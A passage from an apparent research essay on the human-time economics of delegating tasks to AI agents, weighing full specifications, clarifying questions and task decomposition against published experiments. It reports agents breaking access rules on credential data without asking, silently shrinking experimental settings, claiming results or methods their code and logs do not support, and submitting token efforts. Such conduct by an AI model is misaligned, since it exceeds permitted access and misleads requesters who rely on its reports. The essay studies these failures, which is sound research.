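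For a single task, writing the shorter request is a very good trade for the requester. The full specifications averaged about 675 tokens and the user-story versions about 126, a difference of roughly 400 words. Writing those words would take 24 minutes at the 17 words a minute estimated from Petridis and colleagues' study. A typical run cost 12 cents at low effort and 56 cents at maximum effort, so the 29.7% increase with the shorter version adds between 3 and 17 cents. If the requester's time is worth $60 an hour, the 24 minutes cost $24, and it would take about 145 runs at maximum effort for the full specification to save that much in tokens.

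A language model drafted Smékal's specifications, so nobody spent 24 minutes writing each one. Reading and correcting a draft would be quicker, but the person's time would still cost far more than 17 cents.

Bug fixes graded by hidden tests, however, are an easy case for an agent that must infer missing details. The user story for one task in xarray, a data library, still includes a description of the fault, in which an operation silently changes a column's number type, and a suggestion to build a small dataset to see it happen. This gives the agent the whole goal and most of an acceptance test. The agent can find the rest by running the code, reproducing the fault and checking that it has gone. Any repair that produces the right behaviour passes the hidden tests, so the requester's tastes don't matter.

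The tasks also made a large drop in p unlikely. Kimi K3 solved four of the five at least 98% of the time across the different prompts. OpenAI's reviewers had already screened the benchmark for underspecified requests, and the fixes have been public for years, so the model may have seen them in training. Even so, on one task, the raw prompt led to a solution only 47% of the time at low effort, compared with 99% at higher effort.

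### What happens when the answer isn't in the files

Huang and colleagues tested gaps that are much harder to fill. They adapted 48 tasks, such as scheduling meetings, merging data and repairing software, and wrote six incomplete versions of each, in which the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. They ran five models from the DeepSeek, GPT-5.6 and GLM families in each of four agent programs, which supply a model's tools and manage its input. With three attempts at each version, there were 20,160 runs.

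A run counted as successful if it was both complete and compliant. It was complete if it produced the required output and took the required steps, and compliant if it broke none of the rules in the full request, including rules the agent had not seen.

| Request | Complete | Compliant | Successful | Asked for clarification | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | 107 |
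| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 127 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 120 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 181 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 166 |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 126 |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 138 |

Agents usually failed to finish when the request had no clear goal. In one task, the full request asked for the number of lines in a file, and the version with no goal only named the file. A person who received that message would almost certainly ask what the sender wanted, but across all tasks with missing goals, agents asked in less than a third of runs.

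Agents searched more when context was missing or ambiguous. In a sales-report task, the full request identified the authoritative source, while the vaguer version referred only to "available task sources". As in Smékal's experiment, agents used far more tokens when the context was unclear, but this time the extra work rarely led to success.

When requests left constraints unclear, agents generally finished tasks about as often as they did with the full request, but they seldom asked before acting, and about 95% of runs broke at least one of the original rules. In one scheduling task, for example, the full request told the agent not to open protected profiles or a packet containing credentials, and the unclear version omitted that rule.

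The zero success rate for missing constraints is weaker evidence against the agents than it seems. In the scheduling task, the request also told agents to use any readiness or validation material that "appears useful", and the descriptions of the restricted tools no longer warned that they exposed private data, so an agent that used those tools was following its instructions. The ambiguous version is a fairer test because it still told agents not to retrieve secret material, though it too described the restricted tools as useful for the final submission. Across all the tasks with ambiguous constraints, agents broke a rule in more than half of runs and asked for clarification in only about 6%.

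The experiment's design also partly explains the low completion rates. Runs had a five-minute limit, and nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask counted as failing to complete the task. Some requests with missing context also left out how to submit the result. The rates are therefore a poor estimate of how often agents would fail in an office, where a colleague could reply.

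The kind of gap affects how easy the work is to check. A requester can usually see that a task is unfinished, but a broken rule may leave no sign in the result. In one task, a DeepSeek model produced twelve reports on a website's access logs, half from the full request and half from one with ambiguous constraints. All twelve were identical, so someone who checked only the reports would have missed that the agent broke the access rules in five of the runs. A sentence about the reserved machines is therefore worth writing even if the agent would probably leave them alone, because the warmup results won't show whether it did.

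Agents that did well with complete requests could still do poorly when information was missing. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate of the five models with full requests, at 84%, but averaged only 17% across the six incomplete versions. DeepSeek V4 Flash dropped from 82% to 25%. Success rates on benchmarks with careful requests, such as GDPval, may therefore poorly predict which agent will best handle a one-sentence request.

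### How a user's expertise affects the result

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that people who understand their problem succeed more often with a coding agent. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in the task, from novice to expert. An accountant who had never used Python but knew exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce would count as an expert.

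A novice's prompt typically led Claude to take about five actions and produce 600 words of output, while an expert's led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words. But experts also take on different work. After Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation, the model and the month, each step up the five-level expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions and 63% more output, much less than the raw gap.

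Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the user seemed to achieve their aim and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests. After adjustment for the kind of task and user, 15% of novices' sessions met this standard, compared with 28% to 33% for users at intermediate level and above.

This would fit the idea that agents do better when users leave out less, but the link comes partly from how expertise was measured. The model rated expertise using three signals. The first was how precisely the user framed their directions. The second was what the user asked Claude to verify, and a user who asks for tests is also more likely to leave a passing test in the transcript. The third was whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way around, which may depend on how well the session is going.

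Experts may also succeed because they notice mistakes later. In sessions that ran into trouble, verified success was 4% for novices and 15% for experts. The data can't separate the effect of a good first request from the effect of good corrections. An experiment could separate them by randomly giving the same users prompts of different precision and having them all supervise the agent in the same way.

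In a typical session, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Leaving the method to the agent is often safe in software, but in an experiment the method can determine the answer.

### Removing detail from data-science tasks

*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) removed one decision at a time from machine learning tasks. It obscured which quantity the model should predict in 51 tasks and removed the metric for scoring the predictions in 61 others.

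In one task, the agent originally had to predict the number of bicycles hired, in a column called "count". Stoisser and colleagues renamed this column "val_1", added an artificial column called "val_2", and asked the agent to predict "value". They gave the two columns the same spread of values and tried to make them equally easy to predict. Nobody was available to answer questions, but the agent could say in its answer that the target was unclear.

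| Model | Score, target stated | Score, target unclear | Runs using the wrong target | Runs using the wrong metric when none was given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.63 | 0.44 | 43% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.49 | 0.39 | 47% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 59% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.64 | 0.49 | 39% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 63% | 11% |

Agents chose the wrong target about half the time, roughly the rate expected by chance. Newer models have replaced the five tested, but a more capable model could not do much better, because neither the request nor the data showed which target was intended. More worryingly, the agents rarely mentioned the problem. At most 4% of final answers flagged the choice in a way that let the user change it, even when the agent had noticed the ambiguity while working. The wrong submissions ran without errors and had the right format.

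Agents guessed the metric more successfully, probably because they could partly infer it from the type of task. When they guessed wrong, their work could still look finished. One competition scored predictions on how well they ranked the cases by probability, but an agent that did not know this submitted yes-or-no answers.

In another 8% to 49% of runs without a metric, agents made no real attempt and submitted something like a constant prediction. The missing metric does not explain all of these runs, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 33% both without the metric and when it could ask for it.

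Real datasets seldom contain an unlabelled decoy, so these error rates probably don't carry over to ordinary work. But the same problem can arise with labelled data. A request to "predict which customers will leave" could mean within a month or within a year, and the table might have a column for each.

An older experiment on training language models left much more out of the request. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, asked agents to reproduce 19 improvements from a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible. Without hints, the agents recovered no more than 20% of the speedup that people had achieved. With pseudocode of the change, agents using o3-mini recovered about 40%. With a prose description instead, they recovered 16% to 26%, depending on how they searched for solutions.

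These hints contain the invention itself, so the experiment is better evidence about new methods than about everyday omissions. It supports Gonzalez's point that a useful specification of a new method looks a lot like code. However, DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it introduced bugs when it tried to make complex changes. Both models are now well out of date.

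### Why wrong defaults cost more in research

In ordinary programming, a wrong default often causes a visible problem, such as a failed test, a crash, or a misplaced button. But a machine learning experiment can use the wrong method, run without errors, and return a plausible number. The researcher usually doesn't know what the number should be, because the experiment is meant to find that out.

Agents sometimes change the method without mentioning it. *Beyond Execution* (2026) audited 30 attempts to reproduce scientific experiments with AI agents. In six of them, the agent reduced settings such as the batch size or the number of passes through the data to fit the available resources, and did not report the change. The sample is small, but this behaviour would matter in the warmup check. If the run with a long warmup ran out of memory and the agent halved the batch size for that run alone,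 the runs would differ in both warmup length and batch size, and the final table would not show the second difference.

Finding such a change takes more than reading the report. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, collected 800 attempts by agents to take research projects from idea to written report. They describe agents claiming results that their own code did not produce, or methods that their logs show they never ran. A language model that read only the transcripts found 64% of the problems that human experts had marked in 50 attempts. An agent that could also open the code, logs and data, and followed a detailed checklist, found 81%. A researcher may therefore have to read the code to catch a wrong default, which would make V much larger than the time needed to read a results table.

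Reading the code may not settle the matter either, because several methods can be defensible. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI agents test a fixed hypothesis on each of three datasets, one of them from METR's 2025 trial of AI coding tools. The request stated which quantity to estimate but left open how to clean the data, which other variables to include and which statistical model to use.

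An AI auditor rejected about a third of the 4,946 analyses for faults such as invented results. The results of the remaining 3,303 still differed, and on one dataset the estimated effects ranged from negative to positive. Human experts also disagree. When 29 teams analysed the same data on football referees, 20 found significant evidence of bias against darker-skinned players and nine did not. So the disagreement comes largely from what the request leaves open, and a more capable agent would not necessarily remove it.

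The wording of the request also affected the conclusion. Some agents were told that the hypothesis was implausible, while others were strongly encouraged to search for supporting results. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed between these groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible had a much smaller effect. A researcher who writes "show that warmup matters" may therefore get a different answer from one who writes "check whether warmup matters".

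The break-even formula can take account of bad results that pass the check. Let u be the chance that the requester accepts a bad result, and L the human time this eventually costs, including redoing the work. Delegation then saves time only if

S + V < pT − (1 − p)u(L − T).

Suppose the warmup check would take 16 hours by hand, p is 0.7, and a wrong conclusion would waste 80 hours of later work. If the requester misses one bad result in ten, delegation saves time as long as specification and checking together take less than 9.3 hours. If the requester misses half of them, the limit falls to 1.6 hours.

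Better specifications save more time when the requester misses more bad results. Raising p from 0.7 to 0.9 saves 4.5 hours on average when the requester misses a tenth of bad results, and 9.6 hours when they miss half. A researcher should therefore be willing to spend longer specifying an experiment than specifying an equally long programming task with good tests.

A requester can also use compute to find out which gaps matter. Bertran and colleagues suggest running many AI analysts on the same specification and using their disagreements to find the choices it leaves open. A researcher could send the one-sentence warmup request to ten agents and compare their methods before trusting any of their conclusions. But if all ten share a wrong default, they will agree on it. If they all held the peak learning rate fixed, for example, the researcher could not tell from their answers that retuning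 matters.

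## Clarifying a request while the work is under way

A requester who doesn't know which gaps matter can send a short request and let the agent ask about missing details. The third disagreement is whether this takes less human time than writing a full specification at the start. Supporters of short instructions expect a few quick questions to settle whatever the agent can't work out. Sceptics can reply that answering questions is still specification work, and that the questions also interrupt the requester.

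### When a question is worth asking

Suppose an agent is cleaning a collection of text for training, and the request doesn't mention documents in languages other than English. The agent can ask whether to keep them or follow its default. As in the rule from Tirole's model for thinking before sending a request, a wrong choice loses qa minutes on average, where q is now the chance that the default is wrong and a the human time lost if it is. Let k be the time the requester needs to answer, including the time to break off other work and return to it. Asking takes k minutes for certain, so the agent should ask if

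qa > k.

If q is 30%, a is 60 minutes and k is 5 minutes, not asking loses 18 minutes on average, so asking saves a net 13 minutes. The agent might also have to decide whether to delete exact duplicates. Nearly everyone wants that, so suppose the default has only a 2% chance of being wrong. Not asking then loses 1.2 minutes on average, so a five-minute question would waste a net 3.8 minutes. With these times, a question is worthwhile only if the default has more than an 8.3% chance of being wrong.

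Typing "keep them" takes seconds, so most of k comes from the interruption. For someone who is already watching the agent, k might be only a minute, which lowers the threshold to 1.7%. For someone concentrating on other work, k might be 20 minutes, and then even the question about languages isn't worth asking. The agent can reduce k by posting its question, carrying on with its default and letting the requester answer at the next break. If the default is wrong, the agent has to redo some work, but the requester loses little time.

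Redoing work still costs compute. Let c be the cost of the compute that a wrong default would waste, and w the value of a minute of the requester's time. The rule becomes

q(a + c/w) > k.

If wrongly keeping or deleting duplicates would ruin a $300 training run, and the requester's time is worth $1 a minute, the expected loss rises from 1.2 minutes to the equivalent of 7.2 minutes. That makes the question about duplicates worth asking.

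The rule assumes that the agent notices the choice, estimates q reasonably well and uses the answer correctly. If it uses the answer correctly with probability s, a question saves human time only when sqa exceeds k.

### Several questions and several rounds

A clarification round is one exchange in which the agent asks for something the request left out, or the requester supplies it. Several questions in one round share a single interruption. Suppose the interruption takes four minutes and each answer takes one. A question sent alone is then worth asking only if it saves more than five minutes, but an extra question in the same message needs to save only more than one. The question about duplicates saves 1.2 minutes on average, so it is barely worth adding to a message the agent is already sending.

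Later rounds of questions usually save less time, because the agent has already asked about the most doubtful choices. Suppose the agent's default has a 30% chance of being wrong on the first question, 10% on the second and 4% on the third, and each wrong default wastes an hour. Asking the questions then saves an average of 18, 6 and 2.4 minutes, respectively. If each question needs its own five-minute round, the agent should stop after two.

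With n rounds, handing over the task saves time if S + nk + V < pT. A full specification that takes 30 minutes to write takes as long as a five-minute request followed by five rounds of five minutes each. With fewer rounds, the short request is quicker if both give the same probability of success, p. On a seven-hour task, each percentage point of p is worth 4.2 minutes, nearly as much as a round, so the short request can lose its advantage if it lowers p by a few points.

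Rounds in which the requester learns something from a result are different, because much of that thinking would be necessary without an agent too.

### Whether agents ask

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how far asking questions can make up for a vague request. GPT-4o shortened 500 software issues from SWE-bench Verified, mainly by removing details such as code snippets and error messages. GPT-4o also played the user. In that role it could see the full issue and answered only from it, except that it would also say where the relevant files were if asked.

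All six models solved more issues when their instructions required them to ask clarifying questions than when they had only the short version. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score on the full issues, while DeepSeek-V2 reached 59% and Llama 3.1 54%. These percentages can make the recovery look more complete than it was, because a model that asks nothing still solves some issues. For example, a model that solves 60% of issues from the full text and 40% from the short version would reach 89% of its full score by solving about 53%, which closes only two-thirds of the gap.

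The models often failed to ask clarifying questions when asking was optional. Under neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions on 44% of the shortened issues and asked unnecessarily on 8% of the complete ones. Telling it that questions were critical to success cut these rates to 18% and 3%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, however the instructions were worded.

Models also differed in what they asked. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged four questions per issue and Qwen 3 Coder six, but they obtained similar amounts of information. Sonnet explored the code first and asked about what it couldn't find there, which in effect lowers q before the agent decides whether to interrupt anyone. However, Sonnet took more steps when it asked questions, an average of 75 compared with 65 without them.

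These models are now old, but later ones have also differed widely in how readily they ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta et al., 2026) tested three models 100 times each on office tasks with incomplete instructions and gave them a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2 asked most often but succeeded in only 3% of its sessions, compared with 11% for Claude, though the models also differ in other ways and the tasks were hard even with complete instructions. In Huang and colleagues' tests of newer models, agents usually didn't ask even when the request had no stated goal.

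Anthropic published data on real use of Claude Code in February 2026. Its analysis of questions covered 500,000 interactive sessions, according to a figure caption reposted by MarketNews. On the most complex goals, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%, according to a summary by the software company Cosmic. Claude asked more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on simple ones. This pattern fits the rule if harder tasks contain more doubtful choices and a wrong choice wastes more time.

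Darwin AI's *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents* gives Anthropic's figures for the main reasons Claude stopped: 35% of stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 21% to gather diagnostic information, and 13% to clarify a vague request. If the same mix held on the most complex goals, Claude would have stopped to clarify a vague request in about 2% of turns, or about 8% if offering a choice also counts as clarifying. People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context (32% of interruptions). In those cases, Claude had presumably either not noticed the gap or decided not to ask.

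The February figures predate the current models, and they don't show how many of Claude's questions were worth interrupting the work for. A high rate of asking could mean that Claude recognised real gaps or that it asked about things it could have looked up. Experienced users interrupted Claude more often than new ones did, so frequent interruptions by users don't necessarily mean the original request was poor.

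If agents don't ask reliably, the requester may have to watch them work. The rule doesn't include that time, because it counts only the time spent on a question. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, quote a Reddit user who supervised most of an agent's actions and found that this took several times longer than doing the work alone. One complaint is little evidence of how common the problem is. But in their study of 73 experienced users, the failures people rated most severe were the ones they considered hardest to notice, so occasional supervision may not be enough.

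### When the answer arrives

An answer is worth less once the agent has acted on a wrong assumption. Gulati and colleagues cap its value at 1 − C times what it would have been at the start, where C is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing information. In the language example, an answer worth 18 minutes at the start would be worth at most 7.2 minutes once C reached 60%.

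That limit applies when the agent can't undo its actions. If it can delete the wrong dataset and start again overnight, a late answer may still save the requester nearly the full hour, and the loss is mostly compute.

To measure the effect of timing, Gulati and colleagues ran agents on 84 incomplete versions of tasks and supplied the missing information at set points, whether or not the agent would have asked for it. The table gives success rates on two of their three sets, one of short tasks that involve calling software tools and one of repairs to real code. A task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts worked. The percentages in the headings show when the information arrived, as a share of the usual length of a run with complete instructions.

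| Missing information | No answer | 10% | 50% | 90% | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool tasks | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Input data, tool tasks | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, code repair | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Input data, code repair | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

An early answer about the goal recovered nearly all the lost performance on both sets of tasks, but on the tool tasks the same answer was almost no help by the halfway point. When the models in the office tasks chose when to ask, GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through on average and Claude 50%. That would have been too late for a missing goal on the tool tasks.

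The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that answers after the midpoint leave the agent worse off than never asking. But on the code repairs, even answers at the 90% mark raised success by 12 to 25 percentage points. The largest late loss in the table, a fall in success from 33% to 25% on the tool tasks, comes from only 28 combinations of task and model, so about two cases could account for it. When tool tasks lacked background knowledge, success fell more, from 60% with no answer to 40% with an answer at the 70% mark, but that result comes from only five combinations. The code results may also overstate the benefit of late answers, because some repairs took only one action with complete instructions, and for those repairs even the "late" answer arrived at the first action.

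Late answers also wasted more compute. On the office tasks, every action the agent took before an answer at the 10% mark also appeared in a run with complete instructions, but 22% of its actions before an answer at the 90% mark did not. This share is an upper limit on waste, because the agent may have learned something useful from some of the extra actions.

### Instructions spread over several turns

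A requester can also supply the missing details without being asked. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) found that adding details over several messages could produce much worse results than putting everything in the first. They split 600 complete instructions into small pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. Average performance across 15 models and six kinds of task fell by 39%.

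The models did nearly as well with all the pieces in one message as with the original instructions, so splitting the text had lost little information. When the pieces came over several turns, the models tended to guess at missing details, propose a full solution too early and keep relying on it after new details contradicted it. The gap between a model's best and worst attempts at the same instruction also more than doubled. In a smaller experiment, performance suffered even when the user split the instruction over only two turns.

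Repeating all the instructions in a final message recovered part of the loss. GPT-4o averaged 93% with the full instructions at the start, 59% when they were spread over several turns, and 77% when the final message was added. A requester who has sent four corrections may therefore do better to send one complete request that includes them. Spending three minutes on this in a two-hour task saves time overall if it raises p by more than 2.5 percentage points. Starting a new session with the complete request might help more, because the agent's earlier wrong answers would no longer be in its context.

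*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) reports a similar test on newer models. In the simplest version, the user held back some details from the first message and added them over two more turns.

| Task | GPT-5.1, all at once | GPT-5.1, over three turns | GPT-5.5, all at once | GPT-5.5, over three turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 98% | 97% | 99% | 96% |
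| Database queries | 72% | 72% | 80% | 76% |
| Search | 49% | 45% | 65% | 46% |
| Software issues | 72% | 50% | 86% | 80% |

The older result is much weaker with newer models, at least on short tasks. On maths problems from the same collection, Laban and colleagues had found that GPT-4.1's score fell from 92% to 71%. The newer test used fewer turns, which probably explains some of the difference, but the older models also had trouble with two turns. On longer tasks, GPT-5.5 lost much less than GPT-5.1 on software issues but much more on search. There were only 50 software issues and 100 search tasks, so GPT-5.5's six-point fall on software amounts to three issues.

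Changing the task was harder for the models than adding details. When the user first asked for something related and then moved on to the real request, GPT-5.5's maths score dropped to 87.5%. It dropped to 80.5% when the conversation combined additions, corrections and changes of task. On database queries, a reminder that restated exactly what the user currently wanted raised GPT-5.5's score after changes of task from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it scored from a single message. Tack and colleagues did not test the GPT-6 or Claude 5 models, so the remaining loss may be smaller now.

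### Questions compared with a full specification

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches most directly. It uses 100 tasks built from real freelance software jobs that each paid at least $4,000. The agent starts with an incomplete request and questions a simulated client for as long as it likes. It then writes the software without further help, and passes only if the software meets every acceptance test. Two of the smaller models also attempted the tasks under three other conditions: without any questions, with questions during the coding, and with the complete requirements from the start.

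| Model | No questions | Questions during coding | Questions before coding | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 26% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 13% | 39% | 71% |

Asking was far better than guessing, but complete requirements raised the pass rate by another 26 and 32 percentage points. Suppose that a $4,000 job takes 67 hours at $60 an hour, and that the client must do it personally if the AI fails. GPT-5.6 Luna's 26-point gain would then save the client about 17 hours on average. The client should prefer the full specification unless it took over 17 hours longer than writing the short request and answering the AI's questions.

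This probably overstates the advantage of the full specification, because a client would rarely discard a large program over one failed test. GPT-5.6 Luna met 83% of the individual requirements after asking its questions, compared with 93% when it had all the requirements from the start. One more round of clarification might close much of that gap.

The agents' main problem was stopping their questions too early. Across nine models, the client had fully explained an average of only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements when the agent decided it was ready. This is partly because the simulated client answered only within the scope of each question, while a real client might volunteer more. But the simulated client also had the complete requirements at hand and kept answering as long as the agent asked.

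Surprisingly, asking questions during coding worked much worse than asking them beforehand. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that an agent that alternates between asking and coding may confuse its old assumptions with the current requirements, similar to the trouble models have with instructions spread over several turns. The comparison included only the two smaller models, and stronger ones may do better. GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest score of the nine models, passed 67% of the tasks when it asked questions beforehand.

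Asking all the questions first also can't uncover requirements that the client doesn't know yet. In the original conversations between clients and freelancers, about 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the recorded period. The rest came up later, although better early questions might have brought out some of them.

### Errors that build up over repeated edits

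A clarification round can also damage work that was already right, because the agent may change more than the requester asked for. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* summarises experiments that tested this on documents, spreadsheets, code and other files. Models repeatedly made a change to a file and then reversed it, so the file's content should have ended up unchanged. Over 20 iterations, strong models lost roughly 19% to 34% of the content's accuracy, though Python code lost less than 1% on average.

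A loss of 19% to 34% over 20 iterations would be 1% to 2% per iteration, and 5% to 10% after five, if the rate were constant. But the errors were sparse and serious, so a file might go through several edits undamaged and then lose something important in the next. A requester who checks only the paragraph that was supposed to change could miss the loss.

Repeated edits therefore raise V as well as adding interruptions. If the requester must spend ten minutes rereading the whole report in each round, a five-minute answer takes 15 minutes in total, and asking is justified only when the default has a 25% chance of being wrong, up from 8.3%. If the agent asks before it has written anything, there is nothing to reread. The requester can also ask the agent to list every change, which helps if the list comes from a program that compares the two versions and not from the agent's memory.

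Microsoft describes the experiment as a stress test, with little human checking between steps and fairly simple agent software. It expects systems with stronger checks to do better. The low loss for Python suggests the problem may be small for machine learning code, though reports and tables of results could still be vulnerable.

### Records from AI development

Simulated users answer at once and never lose their train of thought, so records of real projects are a useful comparison. *Atria Dawn* (2026) describes how 56 people used agents while developing a language model of that name. For each task, participants recalled the most serious difficulty and what allowed the work to continue. The table covers the 588 tasks for which they gave both answers.

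| How the task moved forward | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| A person added context or clarified requirements | 35.2% |
| A person diagnosed the problem or changed the method | 34.7% |
| A person edited part of the work | 3.2% |
| A person took over | 0.7% |
| Other human help, such as arranging resources | 2.2% |
| The agent recovered without help | 23.0% |
| Nobody resolved the difficulty | 1.0% |

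People helped in 76.0% of these 588 tasks but took over in only about four. The agent usually lacked human knowledge, and could do the rest of the work once it had that knowledge. This fits the idea that a short request can succeed if somebody is available to help later.

At most 35.2% of the tasks moved forward because somebody supplied missing information, so not all of the 76.0% should be counted as clarification. Some of that information may not have existed when the work began. For example, a message that a server is down adds context without correcting a fault in the request. Diagnosing a failed experiment may be work that the researcher would have done anyway. The figures also depend on memory, and the survey left out smaller questions because it asked only about the most serious difficulty in each task.

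Some of the help was probably repetitive. *Atria Dawn* reports that later tasks needed similar diagnoses because what an agent learned from a failed run stayed in that session or its records. A standing instruction file could prevent some of this repetition if agents read and follow it.

People also sent fewer prompts per agent action as the project went on. In the project's logs, the median number of agent actions per human prompt rose from 11.0 to 28.5 between August 7 and September 4 in a group of 22 participants. For a task that takes 285 actions, that is a fall from about 26 prompts to 10. But if tasks also came to take 2.6 times as many actions, the number of prompts per task stayed the same. The prompts could also have become longer, and the ratio counts a quick "continue" the same as a page of corrections.

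OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published the same month, reports similar evidence. In the previous six months, researchers intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person an estimated four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks succeeded, and success rates generally rose between January and July.

The figure covers only successful tasks, and OpenAI doesn't define "intervention". The term could cover an answer to a question, a correction, a change of plan or a warning that the agent was stuck. Without knowing which each one was, nobody can tell how many a better specification would have prevented.

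Neither team recorded how long the help took, which is the information most needed to compare it with writing a full specification. On a six-hour task, a five-minute answer takes 1.4% of T, and a two-hour diagnosis takes a third of it. Either could appear as the single intervention in OpenAI's count or as the recalled difficulty in Atria Dawn's. To compare the two approaches, a team would have to record how long each intervention took, including the interruption, and whether the requester could have supplied the same information at the start.

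## Dividing a task into precisely specified pieces

A requester can also reduce the need for clarification through decomposition, which means dividing a task into smaller pieces and specifying and checking each one separately. The fourth disagreement is whether decomposition makes delegation save more time. Agents usually do better on small, precise tasks, but each piece needs its own specification, and someone has to make the results work together.

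Suppose a researcher needs a pipeline that prepares web pages for training a language model. The pipeline has to extract the text, filter out junk, remove duplicates and convert the rest into tokens. An agent is more likely to write a correct duplicate remover than a correct pipeline. The researcher can check the remover by running it on a few hundred documents with known duplicates, and a failure means redoing only that piece. Four agents can also work on the pieces at once, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the researcher's own working time.

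However, the researcher also has to specify the interfaces between the pieces. If the duplicate remover needs each document's web address, for instance, the extractor has to keep it. Someone then has to run the pieces together and fix whatever doesn't fit. The researcher must understand the task well enough to divide it, which may be the hardest part for someone who has never built such a pipeline.

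### A 16-hour task in four pieces

Suppose the pipeline would take the researcher 16 hours by hand (T). Specifying it as a whole takes one hour (S), checking it takes two (V), and the agent succeeds 40% of the time (p). If the researcher builds it by hand after a failure, the basic formula gives an expected human time of 1 + 2 + 0.6 × 16 = 12.6 hours.

The researcher could instead divide it into four 4-hour pieces. Each piece takes 45 minutes to specify, including its interfaces, and 30 minutes to check, and the agent gets it right 85% of the time. Joining the pieces takes another hour. The expected time is then

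4 × (0.75 + 0.5 + 0.15 × 4) + 1 = 8.4 hours.

Dividing the task saves 4.2 hours. But if each piece takes two hours to specify, the total is 13.4 hours, more than handing over the whole pipeline would take. Dividing the task saves time only if each piece takes less than 1.8 hours to specify.

More generally, let s, v and q be the specification cost, checking cost and success probability of each of m equal pieces, and let I be the time it takes to integrate them. Dividing saves time if

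m(s + v) + I − (S + V) < (q − p)T.

In the example, the left side is 3 hours and the right side is 7.2. The researcher could therefore spend up to 4.2 hours working out how to divide the pipeline before losing the benefit. Some of that work would also be necessary to build the pipeline by hand, so delegating doesn't add all of that time.

Most of the saving comes from losing less when something fails. The figures include a small assumed benefit from precise specifications, since the chance that all four pieces succeed is 0.85^4, or 52%, compared with 40% for the undivided task. Without that benefit, each piece would succeed about 80% of the time, and the total would still be only 9.3 hours.

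Dividing a task into more pieces eventually adds more time than it saves. Suppose every piece takes 1.25 hours to specify and check and 15 minutes to integrate, and the chance that all of them succeed stays at 40%. Two pieces then take 8.9 hours in total, three take 8.7, four take 9.3 and eight take 13.7. Smaller pieces usually take less time to specify, so the best number may be higher than three, but some of the time spent on each piece doesn't shrink with its size.

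### When the pieces affect each other

The example assumes that the pieces are independent, so a failure adds only the four hours needed to redo that piece, and pieces that pass their own checks work together after the planned hour of integration.

If the agents tend to fail together, the average human time stays the same, but all four pieces are more likely to fail at once. All four agents might wrongly assume that every page is in English, for example. The project takes 6 hours of human time if every piece succeeds and 22 if every piece fails. The chance that all four fail is about 0.05% if failures are independent and 15% if the pieces always succeed or fail together.

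The average does change if the pieces work separately but not together. If a failed integration means building the whole pipeline by hand, dividing the task no longer saves anything once integration fails more than about 26% of the time.

*The Specification Gap* (2026) tested whether parts of the same code fitted together when the agents writing them leaned towards incompatible designs, one using lists and the other dictionaries. The parts fitted together more often when the specification was more complete, but sometimes failed to even with a full one. When another agent tried to repair a failed merge, a better specification helped, but an automatic report of the conflicts didn't.

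Agents are not yet good at settling these details among themselves. In *CooperBench* (2026), two coding agents adding different features to the same software had success rates 30% lower on average than one agent building both. Newer models can still have this trouble. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (November 2026) describes failures of Claude Opus 4.8 in which each agent's code passed its own tests but no combination of the two passed. In 15% of conversations, one agent implemented both requirements and the other withdrew.

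Dividing work that has to happen in a strict order can make performance worse. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites results from PlanCraft, a planning test based on Minecraft, where dividing the work among agents reduced performance by 39% to 70%, depending on how the agents were organized. The original researchers blamed the redundant coordination steps that the division created.

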